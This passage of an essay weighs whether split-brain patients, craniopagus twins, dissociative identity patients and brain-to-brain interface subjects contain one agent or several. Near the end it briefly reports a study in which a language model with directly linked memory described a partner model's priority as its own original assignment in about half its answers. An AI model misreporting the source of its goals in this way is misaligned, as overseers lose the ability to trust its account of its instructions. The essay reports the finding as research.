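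Schechter also thinks the idea makes sense, and gave it what she called a preliminary defence in *Partial Unity of Consciousness* (2014). In her later book she objects that it gives the wrong impression of split-brain patients. The states within each hemisphere are closely integrated, while few connections run between the hemispheres. She compares these connections to "a slim pass between two mountains". A theory that focuses on them may be accurate and still leave out the much closer integration within each hemisphere.

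### Schechter's case for two agents

Schechter argues that at least some split-brain patients contain two thinkers, and that each is also an intentional agent, which forms intentions and acts on them.

1. A thinker is a system that thinks, and thinking consists of certain causal processes. Seeing something leads to believing it is there, for example, and beliefs and desires lead to intentions.
2. These processes involve direct interaction between mental states. Indirectly, a belief can cause a sight as easily as a sight can cause a belief, because people go and look for what they believe is there. Only the direct effects distinguish seeing from believing.
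3. After the surgery, direct interaction occurs mostly within each hemisphere. The hemispheres still affect each other constantly, but mostly through movements and the perception of them.
4. Each side has enough of a brain to perceive, want and decide without the other.
5. The patient therefore contains two thinkers. Since each forms its own intentions and acts on them, there are two agents.

Schechter calls the two thinkers L and R. L is the whole patient except for the right hemisphere, and R is the whole patient except for the left, so they share a body and most of the brain below the cortex. This supports her fourth step, because L has what a person has after surgeons remove the right hemisphere, and such people plainly think and act.

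In *Self-Consciousness and “Split” Brains*, Schechter argues that L and R could be exactly alike, even in personality and tastes, and still be two, because their number depends on how their states interact. The MacKays looked for separate priorities and found none. These approaches answer different questions. Identical twins who want the same things still make two decisions, but we can predict their behaviour just as well by treating them as one until their wishes diverge.

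The patient P.O.V., a woman of 27 whose medical report Salisbury quotes, may be a case of divergence. After her surgery, she took one to two hours to dress and up to three hours to shop for food. She found that it helped to get angry and put her wishes into words. Two years after her second operation, she said that when she reached into the closet for what she wanted, "my left comes up and takes something different". She could not put the garment down and had to call her daughter. The trouble persisted at check-ups over 38 months.

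Trouble that lasted this long is hard to dismiss as a series of slips. If the left hand consistently reached for the same kind of thing, such as the red dress, rather than whatever was nearest, that would be strong evidence of a second agent. Speaking aloud would also be a sensible way for L to instruct R, though people with intact brains talk to themselves too.

Most patients have no such trouble, and this was Nagel's reason for rejecting two minds. One reply is that both hemispheres normally receive the same information, because patients can move their eyes and heads. Bayne finds this reply insufficient, since two minds could receive the same information and still care about different things. But L and R share a past and the same bodily needs, so they would probably agree more often than two separate people would. Everyday coordination is therefore only weak evidence against two agents.

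The connections below the cortex are a greater threat to the argument. If L and R interact directly enough through them, the argument's third step is false. Schechter answers that these connections carry little direct interaction and are not the main source of patients' apparent unity. Emotion is her best example. Suppose R sees a funny picture and laughs. L hears the laugh and feels it, and when the experimenter asks why, L says, "A funny picture, I guess." A friend sitting nearby could have made the same guess. She accepts that subtler exchanges must also occur, through hormones for instance, and concludes that L and R are distinct but not completely separate.

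How well the argument works depends on the patient. Schechter applies her claim to P.S., P.O.V., J.W. and L.B., and probably to a fifth patient, C.K., but says it may not be true of N.G., whose hemispheres seem less independent. It may not be true of Pinto's patients either, if they really answered equally well by hand or in speech without cueing. The argument could still be sound in its general form, but it would then describe fewer people.

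### Where direct interaction ends

Roelofs asked Schechter what she meant by "action" and "perception" when she defined direct interaction as interaction that bypasses them. If focusing one's attention is an action, then much of ordinary thought is indirect. If only muscular movement counts, some cases are still awkward, because a person may recognise his own fear only after his body reacts to it, or may use his larynx when he talks to himself.

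Schechter replied that indirect interaction happens within a single mind all the time, so it doesn't show that there are two. For there to be two minds, she requires that the states on one side generally be unable to affect those on the other in the ways typical of their kind, as when R sees something and L forms no belief about it. Each side must also be complex enough to be a thinker on its own. Even if seeing a threat caused fear only through changes in the body, a frightened person would not be two thinkers, because a visual system alone cannot want or decide anything.

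Roelofs then asked whether two minds that interact directly could still be two if the interaction was not systematic enough. Schechter agreed that they could, and mentioned the conjoined twins Krista and Tatiana Hogan as a possible case. He suggested that a device could also create direct interaction between ordinary people by detecting activity in one person's brain and altering activity in another's. Neither person would experience this as doing or perceiving anything.

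Her reply makes the criterion more plausible but less precise. Not every direct connection counts as a merger any longer, but she doesn't say how systematic the interaction must be before two thinkers become one.

### Why Schechter still counts one person

Many people would accept that a split-brain patient has two minds, that the patient is one person, and that every person has exactly one mind. These three claims cannot all be true. Most philosophers reject one of the first two, but Schechter rejects the third.

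Her reason is that L and R cannot tell themselves apart. Ordinarily, I can feel only one body from the inside and move only that body at will. This is how I distinguish myself from other people, long before I have any theory about minds. L and R share a body, so they cannot distinguish themselves from each other this way. L may say of something R has done, "I didn't mean to do that", but never "she did it". P.O.V. likewise complained about her own left hand, not about somebody else.

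On Schechter's account, a person must be able to think of herself as someone whom others notice and judge. Without this ability, she could not feel embarrassed in front of them or relate to them as one person to another. L and R can each think of themselves this way in relation to everyone except each other. Schechter writes in *Self-Consciousness and "Split" Brains* that R can no more feel shy in front of L than Schechter can in front of her own left hand. She concludes that L and R are two thinkers who together make up one person.

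Schechter questions whether people would notice another thinker sharing their body, as some readers insist they would. Someone struggling with addiction may quit and relapse several times in a day and wonder what is wrong with him without suspecting that anyone else is there. Split-brain patients had also lived with severe seizures for years, so they were used to losing control.

It is less clear what would happen if a patient came to believe the theory. Schechter grants that L and R could each infer that the other exists. If L then blamed R for breaking a promise, and R could answer, it would be hard to keep counting them as one person. No such patient is known, though a surgeon reported that one woman briefly referred to herself in the third person after an early operation. The one-person claim also rests mainly on the shared body, so we could learn little from it about two thinkers with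 separate bodies.

### Does an ordinary brain contain several minds?

People can live with one hemisphere. Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect the other to stop severe seizures, and some of these patients finish college and hold regular jobs. In the Wada test, doctors temporarily shut down one hemisphere by injecting a sedative into an artery that supplies it. For a few minutes the patient does language and memory tasks with the other hemisphere, and then the doctors switch sides and repeat the test.

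In *Hemispherectomies and Independently Conscious Brain Regions*, Blackmon (2016) argues from cases in which people lose a brain hemisphere that ordinary brains already contain several minds. He assumes that whether a physical thing has experiences depends only on its own internal physical properties. He claims that there is something it is like to lose a hemisphere, which requires experiencing interaction with that hemisphere and then experiencing its absence. The experience of interacting must depend on the part of the brain that will survive, because nothing that includes the lost hemisphere can interact with it from outside. The surviving hemisphere was therefore conscious before the operation, and by the same reasoning so was the other one, at least if it was healthy.

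The same argument implies many more than two minds. A person also survives the death of a single neuron, so the rest of the brain must already have had a mind before that neuron died, and the same reasoning applies to every other neuron. Blackmon accepts that there may be billions of overlapping minds in one head. Nagel had asked where anyone who counted two minds in a normal brain could stop counting. Blackmon answers that we never knew how much brain a mind requires, so this uncertainty is not new.

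Blackmon's argument has a weakness closer to its start. The whole person may have had the earlier experiences, using both hemispheres, and then carried on with one. Losing a hemisphere would then be like losing a leg, which doesn't imply that the rest of the body was already a separate person. Blackmon says he means a different experience, that of a hemisphere being detached from its neighbour. But we have no reason to believe in that experience unless the surviving hemisphere was already a subject, which is what he set out to prove.

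Schechter rejects the inference that if split-brain patients have two minds, everyone does. In an intact brain, perception in one hemisphere reliably produces beliefs in the other, so by her criterion the hemispheres are not two thinkers. Blackmon deliberately leaves agency aside, and the minds he describes need not be agents. Before an operation, a hemisphere may have no separate influence on what the person does, even if it could act alone afterward.

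### From two hemispheres to two adults

Blackmon quotes the philosopher Paul Churchland, who in 1981 imagined linking people's brains the way the corpus callosum links the hemispheres. Churchland wondered what such links might do for hockey teams and ballet companies. He thought linked people would understand each other "intimately and efficiently, but not propositionally", as one hemisphere understands the other. The rival accounts of split brains lead to different expectations about such people.

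If Nagel is right, a linked economist and physicist might not amount to any whole number of minds, particularly if the link was moderately strong. We could still find out whether they bargained over the money. If their minds were partially unified, they could share one experience, such as the sound of an alarm, while each had experiences the other lacked. That would also leave open who decided what to do about the alarm.

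The switch model does not easily apply to two linked people. Bayne attributes a split-brain patient's single stream of consciousness to systems below the cortex that both hemispheres share, but two living adults each have their own. His explanation therefore gives no reason to expect them to take turns being conscious if only their cortices were linked. Engineers who linked two emulations could choose whether to join the deeper systems as well.

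On Blackmon's view, the economist's mind would continue inside the network no matter how strong the link became, because his brain could still be conscious if someone cut the link. This might matter a great deal to him, but it would not mean that he still had a separate vote.

Schechter's criterion gives the most definite test for agents. Two people whose link passed along only images and a few feelings would remain two agents. If the link let their perceptions, beliefs and desires interact as they do within one brain, the two people might become a single agent, even if they had started with opposite goals and the new agent felt torn for a long time.

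Her argument for one person carries over less well. L and R never had separate names, and they had no separate memories until the operation. The economist and the physicist would start with separate names and memories, and if they were not emulations they would have separate bodies too. From the first day the economist could say of the physicist, "she wants to publish", but L never says that of R. So if the link were weak, the economist and the physicist would be two persons as well as two agents, unlike L and R. A stronger link might gradually make it impossible to tell them apart. If the economist came to remember the physicist's life as vividly as his own, he might no longer be sure which of them had promised to keep the equation secret.

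## Conjoined twins with joined brains, and single brains with several identities

Krista and Tatiana Hogan, born in British Columbia in October 2006, are joined at the head, and a band of tissue runs between their brains. Their doctors believe it connects one twin's thalamus to the other's. The thalamus relays signals from every sense except smell. Each twin has her own body and her own two hemispheres, so the band links two whole brains. A review cited in *Fetal MRI findings in conjoined twin pregnancies* found fused brain tissue in about 30 per cent of twins joined at the head, but the Hogans' doctors knew of no other pair with a band like theirs.

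Most of what is known about the twins comes from their family, journalists and film-makers. The philosopher Tom Cochrane, in *A Case of Shared Consciousness* (2020), found no first-hand scientific report on them in any academic journal, and he regretted having to rely on documentaries that pick incidents for their entertainment value. *A Higher Dimension of Consciousness* (2022) also noted the lack of formal tests. The twins' neurosurgeon, Douglas Cochrane, told Vancouver Magazine in *What does the future hold for the Twins Who Share a Brain?* (2011) that he did not want to turn the girls into medical curiosities and would wait until they were older. They turned 20 in October 2026, but no formal study of them seems to have appeared.

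### What passes between the twins

The best evidence for a working link concerns vision. *Could Conjoined Twins Share a Mind?* (Dominus, 2011) describes a test the neurosurgeon carried out when the girls were two. He covered Krista's eyes, attached electrodes to her scalp and flashed a strobe light at Tatiana. Krista's brain responded strongly at the back, where the visual areas are, and the test also worked the other way round. He did not publish the results, and scalp electrodes are poor at locating activity. Still, a response in the twin whose eyes were covered suggests that some signal crossed between the brains.

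The hospital ran more electrical tests in June 2011. Maclean's, in *Tatiana and Krista go to school* (2011), quotes the twins' mother as saying the results showed that Tatiana can see through both of Krista's eyes, but Krista can see through only one of Tatiana's. This is a parent's summary of a medical report, and electrodes can show that a signal arrived but not what the child saw.

An informal test by the girls' neurologist, Juliette Hukin, addressed that question more directly. According to Dominus, Hukin handed Tatiana a stuffed turkey where Krista could not see it, and asked Krista what her sister was holding. Krista paused and said, "Robin?" Hukin thought this was extraordinary. David Carmel, a cognitive neuroscientist, suggested that Krista might instead have felt some small, familiar movement that her sister made when she saw a toy bird. Split-brain researchers also have difficulty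 ruling out such cross-cueing, and it is harder to rule out in two people whose skulls are joined.

Touch and taste also seem to pass between the twins. When Dominus tickled Tatiana's foot where Krista couldn't see, Krista said, "Now do me." *'God made it so they would never have to be alone'*, in Maclean's, reports that Tatiana almost gags when Krista eats a pickle. The twins' mother says they detect a touch on each other's body more easily than they see what the other sees, and the family thinks the girls have to make an effort to "tune in" to each other's vision.

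Second-hand accounts can muddle even simple facts. Cochrane writes that Tatiana enjoys ketchup and Krista tries to stop her eating it. Dominus reports the opposite. Krista herself told Maclean's that she likes ketchup, while Tatiana said "Yuck."

Each twin also controls one of the other's limbs. Cochrane cites a 2014 documentary which reported that, according to brain scans, Tatiana's brain processes signals from both her arms, her right leg and Krista's right arm, while Krista's brain processes signals from both her legs, her left arm and Tatiana's left leg. Each twin can move these limbs at will. The films suggest that each can also move all her own limbs, in which case both control Krista's right arm and Tatiana's left leg. It would be useful to know what happens if they try to move one of these two limbs in different directions at once.

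The twins only partly share pain. Cochrane reports that during one headache, Krista first said her sister had a headache, and then both girls howled at the same instant. When asked later which of them gets the headache, Tatiana said, "both of us". But when Tatiana landed hard on her buttock while sledging, Krista said she had felt it but it had not hurt her. She had still cried, because her sister was hurt.

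Their mother says that when one twin is angry the other automatically becomes angry, and that she has never seen one happy without the other. Cochrane adds that there are no reports of the twins feeling different emotions at the same time. Dominus, however, describes a dinner at which Krista took a bite of chicken and called it "yummy" while Tatiana was already crying about the taste. Both girls ended up in tears, so the mood may have spread, but only after some time and a lot of hair-pulling.

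The twins said in a 2017 documentary that they can talk silently, and relatives had suspected it for years. In Maclean's *A piece of their mind*, their mother describes Tatiana breaking a silence to say "Stop that!" and smack her sister. The family also told Dominus that the girls would get up without a word and fetch a cup, which Tatiana would hand to Krista to drink from. Dominus spent five days with them and did not see this happen.

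Cochrane proposes a test that nobody is known to have tried. The twins would silently agree on a number between one and a thousand and then say it aloud at the same time. Two people choosing at random would match about once in a thousand tries. Sisters might match more often because they favour the same numbers, so an experimenter could improve the test by showing one twin a random number and asking the other to say it. Success would be good evidence that thoughts can cross the bridge, but not that the twins are a single agent, because two people can also agree on a number by telephone.

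### Two sets of wishes

The quarrel over the chicken is better evidence about agency than any of the sensory tests. According to Dominus, Tatiana spat the food out, covered her mouth and crawled under the table. Krista strained with her neck to pull her sister back up and tried to push the chicken into her mouth, saying "Krista likes it!" Tatiana sobbed that she was getting out of there.

Each twin kept to her own aim when the other got in the way, and tried one method after another, which would be very hard to explain with a single set of goals. One person can have mixed feelings about a food, and a split-brain patient's hand can grab the wrong shirt by mistake, but neither case involves two sustained efforts against each other. Sharing the taste also made the conflict worse, since Krista could not enjoy her dinner without her sister having to taste it.

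Peter Freed, a psychiatrist who studies brain imaging, told Dominus that the twins were like two rival banks whose secretaries pass each other visitors and memos without their bosses' permission. Each boss still makes the decisions for their own bank, but the information they receive keeps changing because of what the other boss does.

The twins also show separate wills in many smaller ways. *How Conjoined Twins Are Making Scientists Question the Concept of Self*, in The Walrus, mentions arguments over where to walk and when to get up. When the girls were younger, they fought by scratching and slapping, and Dominus saw each girl's hand fly to her own cheek to soothe the pain. The pain didn't stop the fights, so if each girl felt the blows she struck, sharing pain did not give them a shared interest in peace.

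They also make something like deals. Their mother believes they have a private system for deciding whose turn it is to choose where they go. One morning Krista grabbed a pink sweatshirt, then gave it up to Tatiana and took the grey one. Taking turns is consistent with a coalition, though people also do it out of affection. When their mother tries to discipline one twin, the other defends her sister, so both usually go into time out.

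Krista said "I am just me," and Tatiana repeated it. When the twins were four, Dominus never heard either of them say "we." By the time of the later films, Cochrane reports, they used both singular and joint pronouns fluently, with occasional slips. Krista's meaning was less clear earlier, when she announced "I have two pieces of paper" although each girl had one, and both nodded. She may have been counting for the pair, or she may have used the wrong words because she was four and behind in learning to talk.

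Sleep also gives some evidence of independence. In 2011 Vancouver Magazine predicted that the twins would always wake together, because the thalamus governs wakefulness, but the 2017 documentary reported that one can sleep while the other is awake. As Cochrane points out, this doesn't prove there are two minds, since some animals sleep with one half of the brain at a time.

In April 2015 Tatiana had a severe seizure in a swimming pool. Throughout it, Krista cried that she could not feel her sister and thought Tatiana was dead. Krista could evidently still think, speak and worry about Tatiana while Tatiana was incapacitated. This does not show that the twins were two agents beforehand, because a patient can also carry on with one hemisphere during a Wada test. But it does suggest that Krista normally felt something from her sister and could recognise that it came from someone else. Their mother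 told Maclean's that the twins still shared vision after the seizure, but that their silent conversations became intermittent.

Schechter, in her exchange with Roelofs about *Self-Consciousness and "Split" Brains*, counts the twins as distinct thinkers. She points out that they might share eyes without sharing any mental states. Krista might see whatever Tatiana's eyes point at, whether or not Tatiana experiences it. Even the visual link would then not be direct interaction in Schechter's sense.

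The twins' everyday cooperation is weak evidence that they share a will, because they cannot leave each other. Surgeons judged that separating them could kill them. Ladan and Laleh Bijani, Iranian sisters who were also joined at the head but lacked the bridge, cooperated for 29 years, yet they wanted to part so badly that they chose surgery with even odds of survival. Both died in 2003.

### Can two people have the same experience?

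The twins look like two agents, but they might share some experiences. Cochrane sets out three possibilities. The twins could have one unified consciousness. They could have two overlapping ones, so that a particular pain belongs to both. Or they could have two separate ones that often contain matching experiences.

He thinks it unlikely that the twins share a single stream of consciousness, but surprisingly hard to refute. Their different tastes and their arguments with each other don't rule it out, because one stream of consciousness might support two personalities. The best evidence against it is that each twin seems to feel in control of movements that the other doesn't. If only Krista can move Krista's legs, only she should feel that she is moving them.

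The second possibility is what philosophers call a shared token experience, one particular experience with two owners. Two people watching one television share a token picture, while two people watching the same film on separate sets see two pictures of the same type. The rest of each twin's experience could still differ. Cochrane imagines both twins hearing a single D, one with an F sharp and the other with an F natural, so that the chords sound different but the D in them is the same. By the same reasoning, the twins could share the taste of ketchup while one loved it and the other hated it.

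On the third possibility, a signal might split before it becomes conscious and produce a separate experience in each brain, or Krista's experience might cause a copy of itself in Tatiana. Both versions, like the shared version, fit everything the twins do and say. Cochrane concludes that no practical test can decide between them. A decisive test would have to alter the quality of one twin's experience and check whether the other's changed too, which is beyond current neuroscience and would be far too invasive.

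He therefore argues from a general claim about brains, that conscious content is local. His argument runs roughly as follows.

1. The brain has no single place where everything comes together and becomes conscious. Neuroscientists have not found one and do not expect to.
2. The brain generally does not copy content from place to place in order to make it conscious. Copying would be wasteful, and evolution tends to reuse what is already there. Damage to a particular site can also remove one aspect of experience, and stimulating a site can produce one.
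3. So each aspect of an experience occurs where the brain processes it, even if something elsewhere is needed to make it conscious.
4. Some important processing of pain happens in the thalamus or before it. When Krista's arm is hurt, this processing takes place in Krista's brain, and Tatiana can feel the pain only by gaining access to it.
5. When both twins are conscious of the pain, they are therefore conscious of one and the same content. Later stages, such as working out where the pain is or what to do about it, may be separate.

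Two theories of consciousness give reason to doubt that the twins' shared processing produces a shared experience. Bayne holds that the parts of an experience become conscious only as a group, which would make consciousness depend on activity across a whole brain. The philosopher Jesse Prinz holds that perceptions become conscious when the brain has integrated them at a fairly high level and made them available to working memory, a stage he places after the thalamus. If either theory is right, the twins may share only unconscious processing, and each may have her own pain.

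Cochrane replies that these theories concern what makes content conscious, not where it is located, just as a lamp's light is in the room even if the power station it needs is miles away. Tatiana's working memory and Krista's could each do what is needed to make the same content conscious. He concedes that this answer fails if consciousness is just the integration of content across a whole system, because the twins do not form a single system.

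His second premise is the weakest. Damage to a site can show that the site is needed, but the content could still be further along, just as cutting a cable blanks a screen even though the picture was never in the cable. The visual cortex also contains several maps of the same scene, so brains do sometimes duplicate information. And the neurosurgeon explains the strobe test by saying that the signal splits at the thalamus and travels to each girl's own visual cortex, which sounds more like two experiences than one. The philosopher was wise to rely on pain instead, but the sledging accident suggests that the twins may not share its unpleasantness.

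If Cochrane's argument succeeds, it would show that there can be fewer experiences than a separate count for each person would give, but it would not change the number of agents. He allows that the twins could take different attitudes to a shared sensation, and people's attitudes drive their choices. He also suggests that ordinary people might come to share experiences, given time to adjust to a link, and that access to all the conscious content in another brain would produce a single consciousness. The economist and the physicist might then share a single headache and still disagree about whether to publish.

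### Two brains that run one body

Abby and Brittany Hensel, born in Minnesota in 1990, have two heads on one torso. Their brains and spinal cords are separate. Each controls one arm and one leg, and each feels touch on her own side, with a little overlap in the middle. Yet together they walk, swim, play the piano and drive. When they drive, Abby works the controls on the right, Brittany works the controls on the left, and they both steer. They took their driving tests separately because state law required each of them to have a licence.

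They also write emails as one person, with little discussion, because each can anticipate what the other feels. They say "I" when they agree and use their own names when they don't. Nobody takes this as a sign that they are one agent. At university they considered specialising in different areas of teaching, but gave up the idea because the extra coursework was too much.

The Hensels coordinate at least as smoothly as the Hogans, even though their brains are not linked. So when Krista and Tatiana drag a bench across a room in silence, they may not be sharing intentions, or even sending signals across the bridge. Years of practice and the ability to feel each other's tugs through their joined bodies may be enough. The Hensels' use of "I" is also a reason not to read much into the Hogans' pronouns.

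### One brain that seems to hold several people

Dissociative identity disorder, once called multiple personality disorder, raises the opposite problem. Psychiatrists diagnose it in people who seem to have two or more distinct identities and who report gaps in memory. A patient may use one name in the morning and another in the afternoon, when she has different tastes, gives a different account of her life, and says she remembers nothing of the morning. Her corpus callosum is intact, so if her identities are separate agents, even all the connections in a normal brain do not guarantee a single agent.

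The psychologist Rafaële Huntjens and her colleagues have tested whether the memory gaps are as complete as patients report. In *Interidentity Amnesia for Neutral, Episodic Information in Dissociative Identity Disorder* (2003), they studied 31 patients and 50 people without the disorder, and asked half of the latter to fake this kind of amnesia. A patient learned a list of words in one identity, switched to another, and learned a second list. If she could not access the first list after the switch, she should have had trouble recognising its words, and they should not have interfered with her memory of the second list.

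Twenty-one of the patients said they remembered nothing of the first learning session. Yet the patients' recall and recognition scores did not differ from those of the ordinary controls, so the information had evidently been available to both identities.

In *Inter-Identity Autobiographical Amnesia in Patients with Dissociative Identity Disorder* (2012), Huntjens, Verschuere and McNally tested memory for personal details, because amnesia might protect patients from painful or personal memories rather than from word lists. They studied 11 patients, 27 ordinary controls and 23 people who simulated the disorder. Participants pressed one key for words they had memorised and another for everything else. People are slower to press the second key when a word means something to them personally. The patients slowed down for details from another identity's life that they had said they did not know.

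This doesn't show that the patients were lying, because a name can feel familiar to a patient and slow her down even if she can't say why. Huntjens and her co-authors recommended that the disorder's definition describe the amnesia as something patients experience subjectively.

The disorder is disputed. Many clinicians believe it develops when severe trauma prevents a child from forming one integrated identity. Sceptics think that suggestible people learn from therapists, films and books to interpret their troubles as the work of several selves. Reinders and colleagues tested the sceptical view in *Fact or Factitious?* (2012). They compared 11 patients with 18 people, ten of them unusually prone to fantasy, who acted out two identities. The patients' bodies and brains reacted differently to a script about a traumatic memory depending on which identity they were in, and the actors did not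 reproduce the pattern. This is evidence against simple pretence, but weaker evidence against the sceptics' full account, because a patient who has lived with her identities for years has had far more practice than someone who learned a role for a study.

How the identities arose matters less for counting agents than whether each has its own goals. Huntjens's experiments do not settle this, because two agents can share every memory and still want different things. A patient who saves money in one identity and spends it in another might contain two agents. But a smoker who throws away his cigarettes at night and buys more in the morning also undoes his own plans, and most people would call him one conflicted agent. A better test, as with split brains, would offer one identity a gain at the other's expense. Until someone runs it, the disorder is an uncertain counterexample to the idea that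 a well-connected brain contains only one agent.

The Hogan twins are a much better counterexample to the idea that any rich link between brains is enough to produce a single agent. Their connection formed before birth, so they did not have to learn to use it as adults, and they have shared almost every moment of their lives. Both facts should have made a merger more likely, but the twins still grew up wanting different dinners and fighting about it.

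Their link runs through a relay for the senses, however, and Hukin told Maclean's that most of the girls' brain tissue is separate. There is no known direct connection between the twins' frontal areas, which do much of the planning and choosing. If engineers joined the economist and the physicist at the thalamus, she might taste his coffee and he might see her equations, but they would probably remain two agents. The twins' case gives much less reason to think the pair would remain two if the link joined the parts of the brain that weigh one wish against another.

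## Experiments that link separate brains

The Hogan twins were born with their connection, but since 2013 researchers have also built artificial ones, called brain-to-brain interfaces. A computer records activity in one brain, converts it into a signal and delivers the signal to another brain, usually with electrical or magnetic pulses. These experiments show what can pass between two brains but less about agency, because the experimenters nearly always decided what the subjects would try to do and gave them no conflicting interests to resolve.

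### Rats that worked for water

Pais-Vieira, Lebedev and colleagues (2013), in *A Brain-to-Brain Interface for Real-Time Sharing of Sensorimotor Information*, linked rats in pairs. One rat, the encoder, pressed whichever of two levers had a light on above it. Electrodes recorded activity in its motor cortex, and a computer converted this into electrical pulses delivered to the motor cortex of a second rat, the decoder. The decoder had to choose the same lever, guided only by the pulses. Three encoders and four decoders took part. The decoders were right 64 per cent of the time, and fell to chance (50 per cent) when the researchers disconnected the cable. In a second experiment, the encoder felt the width of a gap with its whiskers, and the decoders were right 62 per cent of the time. They did equally well when the encoder was in Brazil and the decoder was in North Carolina.

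The link carried very little information. *A UDP Packet Format Establishing Adress Event Representation Communication* (2025) describes the signal as a single number. The decoders had already learned that a train of pulses meant one lever and a single pulse meant the other.

Each rat worked for its own water, but the researchers gave the encoder an extra drink whenever the decoder chose correctly. After the decoder made a mistake, the encoder's brain signal became clearer, and in the lever task the encoder also responded faster. Pais-Vieira and colleagues saw such adjustments as a sign that the pair had become a more complex system. But the encoder could have been responding to the missing drink without knowing that another rat existed.

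Two years later the same laboratory connected three or four rats at a time (Pais-Vieira, Chiuffa and colleagues, *Building an organic computing device with multiple interconnected brains*, 2015). In one task, a computer gave the first rat one of two pulse patterns, inferred from its brain activity which one it had received, and gave the inferred pattern to the next rat. The message went through three rats and back to the first. All four steps were correct 35 per cent of the time, which implies about 77 per cent accuracy per step. Chance was 6 per cent, and a single rat doing all four steps got 16 per cent.

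Another task sounds more like a merger, although the rats' brains exchanged no information. Four rats received the same pulses at the same moment, and all of them got water if the brain activity of at least three then rose and fell together. They had only the timing of the pulses, the reward and some contact through plastic panels to guide them. They succeeded on 58 per cent of trials, up from 46 per cent before the session, when there were no pulses and no water. When the researchers stopped giving water, success fell to 31 per cent, so the synchrony seems to have depended on each rat's own thirst.

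### Monkeys that shared an arm

Ramakrishnan, Ifft and colleagues (2015), in *Computing Arm Movements with a Monkey Brainet*, had four monkeys work in groups of two or three to move a virtual arm. The monkeys sat in separate rooms and watched the arm on a screen while a computer decoded from each monkey's brain activity where the arm should go. In the simplest version, the computer averaged the results from two monkeys. The monkeys got juice when the arm reached its target. A group of three improved from 20 to 78 per cent correct over 11 sessions.

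Signals reached each monkey's brain only through its eyes, but the brains still adapted to the arrangement. In one version, one monkey controlled only left and right and the other only up and down. Over three weeks the monkeys specialised, and each brain's activity came to better represent the direction that monkey controlled than the direction it didn't.

The arm's single path isn't evidence of a single agent, because a computer programmed by the researchers did the averaging. The monkeys' efforts also varied separately. In the group of three, any two could reach the target without the third, and one monkey often made up for another that was contributing little. We would expect this from three animals that each want juice and can each lose interest.

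### People who sent each other yes or no

*A Direct Brain-to-Brain Interface in Humans* (Rao, Stocco and colleagues, 2014) describes the first link between human brains, which joined six people in pairs. In a computer game, the sender could see when to fire a cannon but had no way to fire it. He imagined moving his hand, electrodes on his scalp detected this, and a magnetic pulse over the receiver's motor cortex made her hand press a touchpad. The sender alone decided when to fire, so the link bypassed the receiver's judgement instead of combining it with his.

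Jiang, Stocco and colleagues (2019) gave the receiver more to do in *BrainNet*. Five groups of three people played a game like Tetris. In each group, the receiver had to decide whether to rotate a falling block but could not see the gap it had to fill. Two senders could see the gap, and each answered yes or no by looking at one of two flashing lights. Scalp electrodes detected which light each sender was looking at. A "yes" triggered a magnetic pulse strong enough to make the receiver see a flash, while a "no" triggered a weaker pulse that produced no flash. The receiver then made her own choice by looking at a light. The senders saw her choice and could send a correction. On average, the groups got 13 of 16 blocks right.

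The experimenters also made one sender's messages wrong in 10 of the 16 trials in each group. The receivers gradually learned to follow the other sender. They were treating the flashes as advice and working out whose advice to trust, which is how separate agents deal with each other, whereas a person doesn't have to learn which of her own hemispheres to trust.

Jiang and colleagues point out that their players knew about the task and their partners, whereas the networked rats knew about neither. But the experimenters set the goal and paid the players for their time, whatever their role. No player stood to gain if another lost, so the game couldn't test whether they would still act together if their interests conflicted.

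### The newest links

The human experiments have not become much richer since then. *Mine or Yours?* (October 2026) still described the signals passed between human brains as simple and mostly binary. The most precise recent link runs from a person to mice. In *High‐Precision, Low‐Threshold Neuromodulation With Ultraflexible Electrode Arrays for Brain‐to‐Brain Interfaces* (Ye, Tian and colleagues, 2025), a volunteer looked at one of eight flickering targets, each of which stood for a command to two mice, such as "first mouse left, second mouse right", and electrodes in the mice's brains made them turn. One pair of mice turned as commanded on 95 per cent of trials and another pair on 97.5 per cent.

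The experimenters chose each command, so the volunteer was not pursuing a plan of his own. The mice had even less control, since the current turned them whether or not they wanted to go that way. A link can therefore be very reliable without joining any goals. *Optogenetic Brain–Computer Interfaces* describes a similar link between mice, in which signals from one mouse's brain made a second mouse copy the first one's running.

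In *Cortically Interfaced Human Avatar Enables Remote Volitional Grasp and Shared Discriminative Touch* (2025), a participant with severe loss of movement and feeling in the arms used a brain implant to control another person's hand and handle real objects with it. The computer stimulated the second person's muscles, not their brain. One person's intention moved another person's body, but the second person was helping voluntarily and could have left.

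In *Merging Minds* (2023), Lyreskog, Zohny and colleagues distinguish links that help individuals collaborate from links that create a new joint entity. They suggest that present technology may connect minds without forming collective ones. The experiments fit this description, because the links carried a stimulus, an answer or a command, and none carried one subject's preference into another's reasoning.

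The closest thing to such a test used language models. *Mine or Yours?* describes experiments in which one model received information about a partner model's priority. When the priority arrived as a signed text message, the model always attributed it to the partner. When the researchers linked the two models' internal memories directly and gave them equal weight, the receiving model described the partner's priority as its own original assignment in about half its answers. If people reacted in the same way, the physicist might adopt the economist's goal of profit and believe it had always been hers. She and the economist could still be two agents, and their separate memories and bodies might help them notice when a wish came from the other person. Still, the result is a good reason not to rely on linked people's reports of whose wishes are whose.

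### How much a link could carry

A richer link might do what these experiments did not. If the corpus callosum, the brain's own link between its hemispheres, has 200 million fibres and each carries one bit per second, enough to answer one yes-or-no question, it would carry 200 million bits per second. That is about five million times the rate of speech, which *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) puts at about 39 bits per second across 17 languages. In BrainNet, the reliable sender conveyed about a third of a bit per message, and each message took ten seconds to choose, which is more than a thousand times slower than talking.

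One bit per fibre is a guess, and the answer is proportional to it. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* reports an old estimate of 0.3 bits per second for a nerve fibre from the ear, and figures for the eye that work out at about 10 bits per second per cell. Neighbouring fibres may also carry much the same information, so adding up their rates could count it many times over.

| Assumption about 200 million fibres | Bits per second | Multiple of speech |
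|---|---|---|
| 1 bit each | 200 million | 5 million |
| 0.3 bits each, as for the ear | 60 million | 1.5 million |
| 10 bits each, as for the eye | 2 billion | 50 million |
| 1 bit each, but 99.9 per cent of it repetition | 200,000 | 5,000 |

The corpus callosum carries more information than speech in every row, but the comparison is not quite fair. The figure for speech counts only the information in the words and not the rest of the sound, while the figure for the fibres leaves out nothing except in the last row. A CD-quality recording of the same speech takes 705,600 bits per second, and the corpus callosum carries only about 280 times as much. So "five million times" is a poor guide to how much more two linked people would understand of each other.

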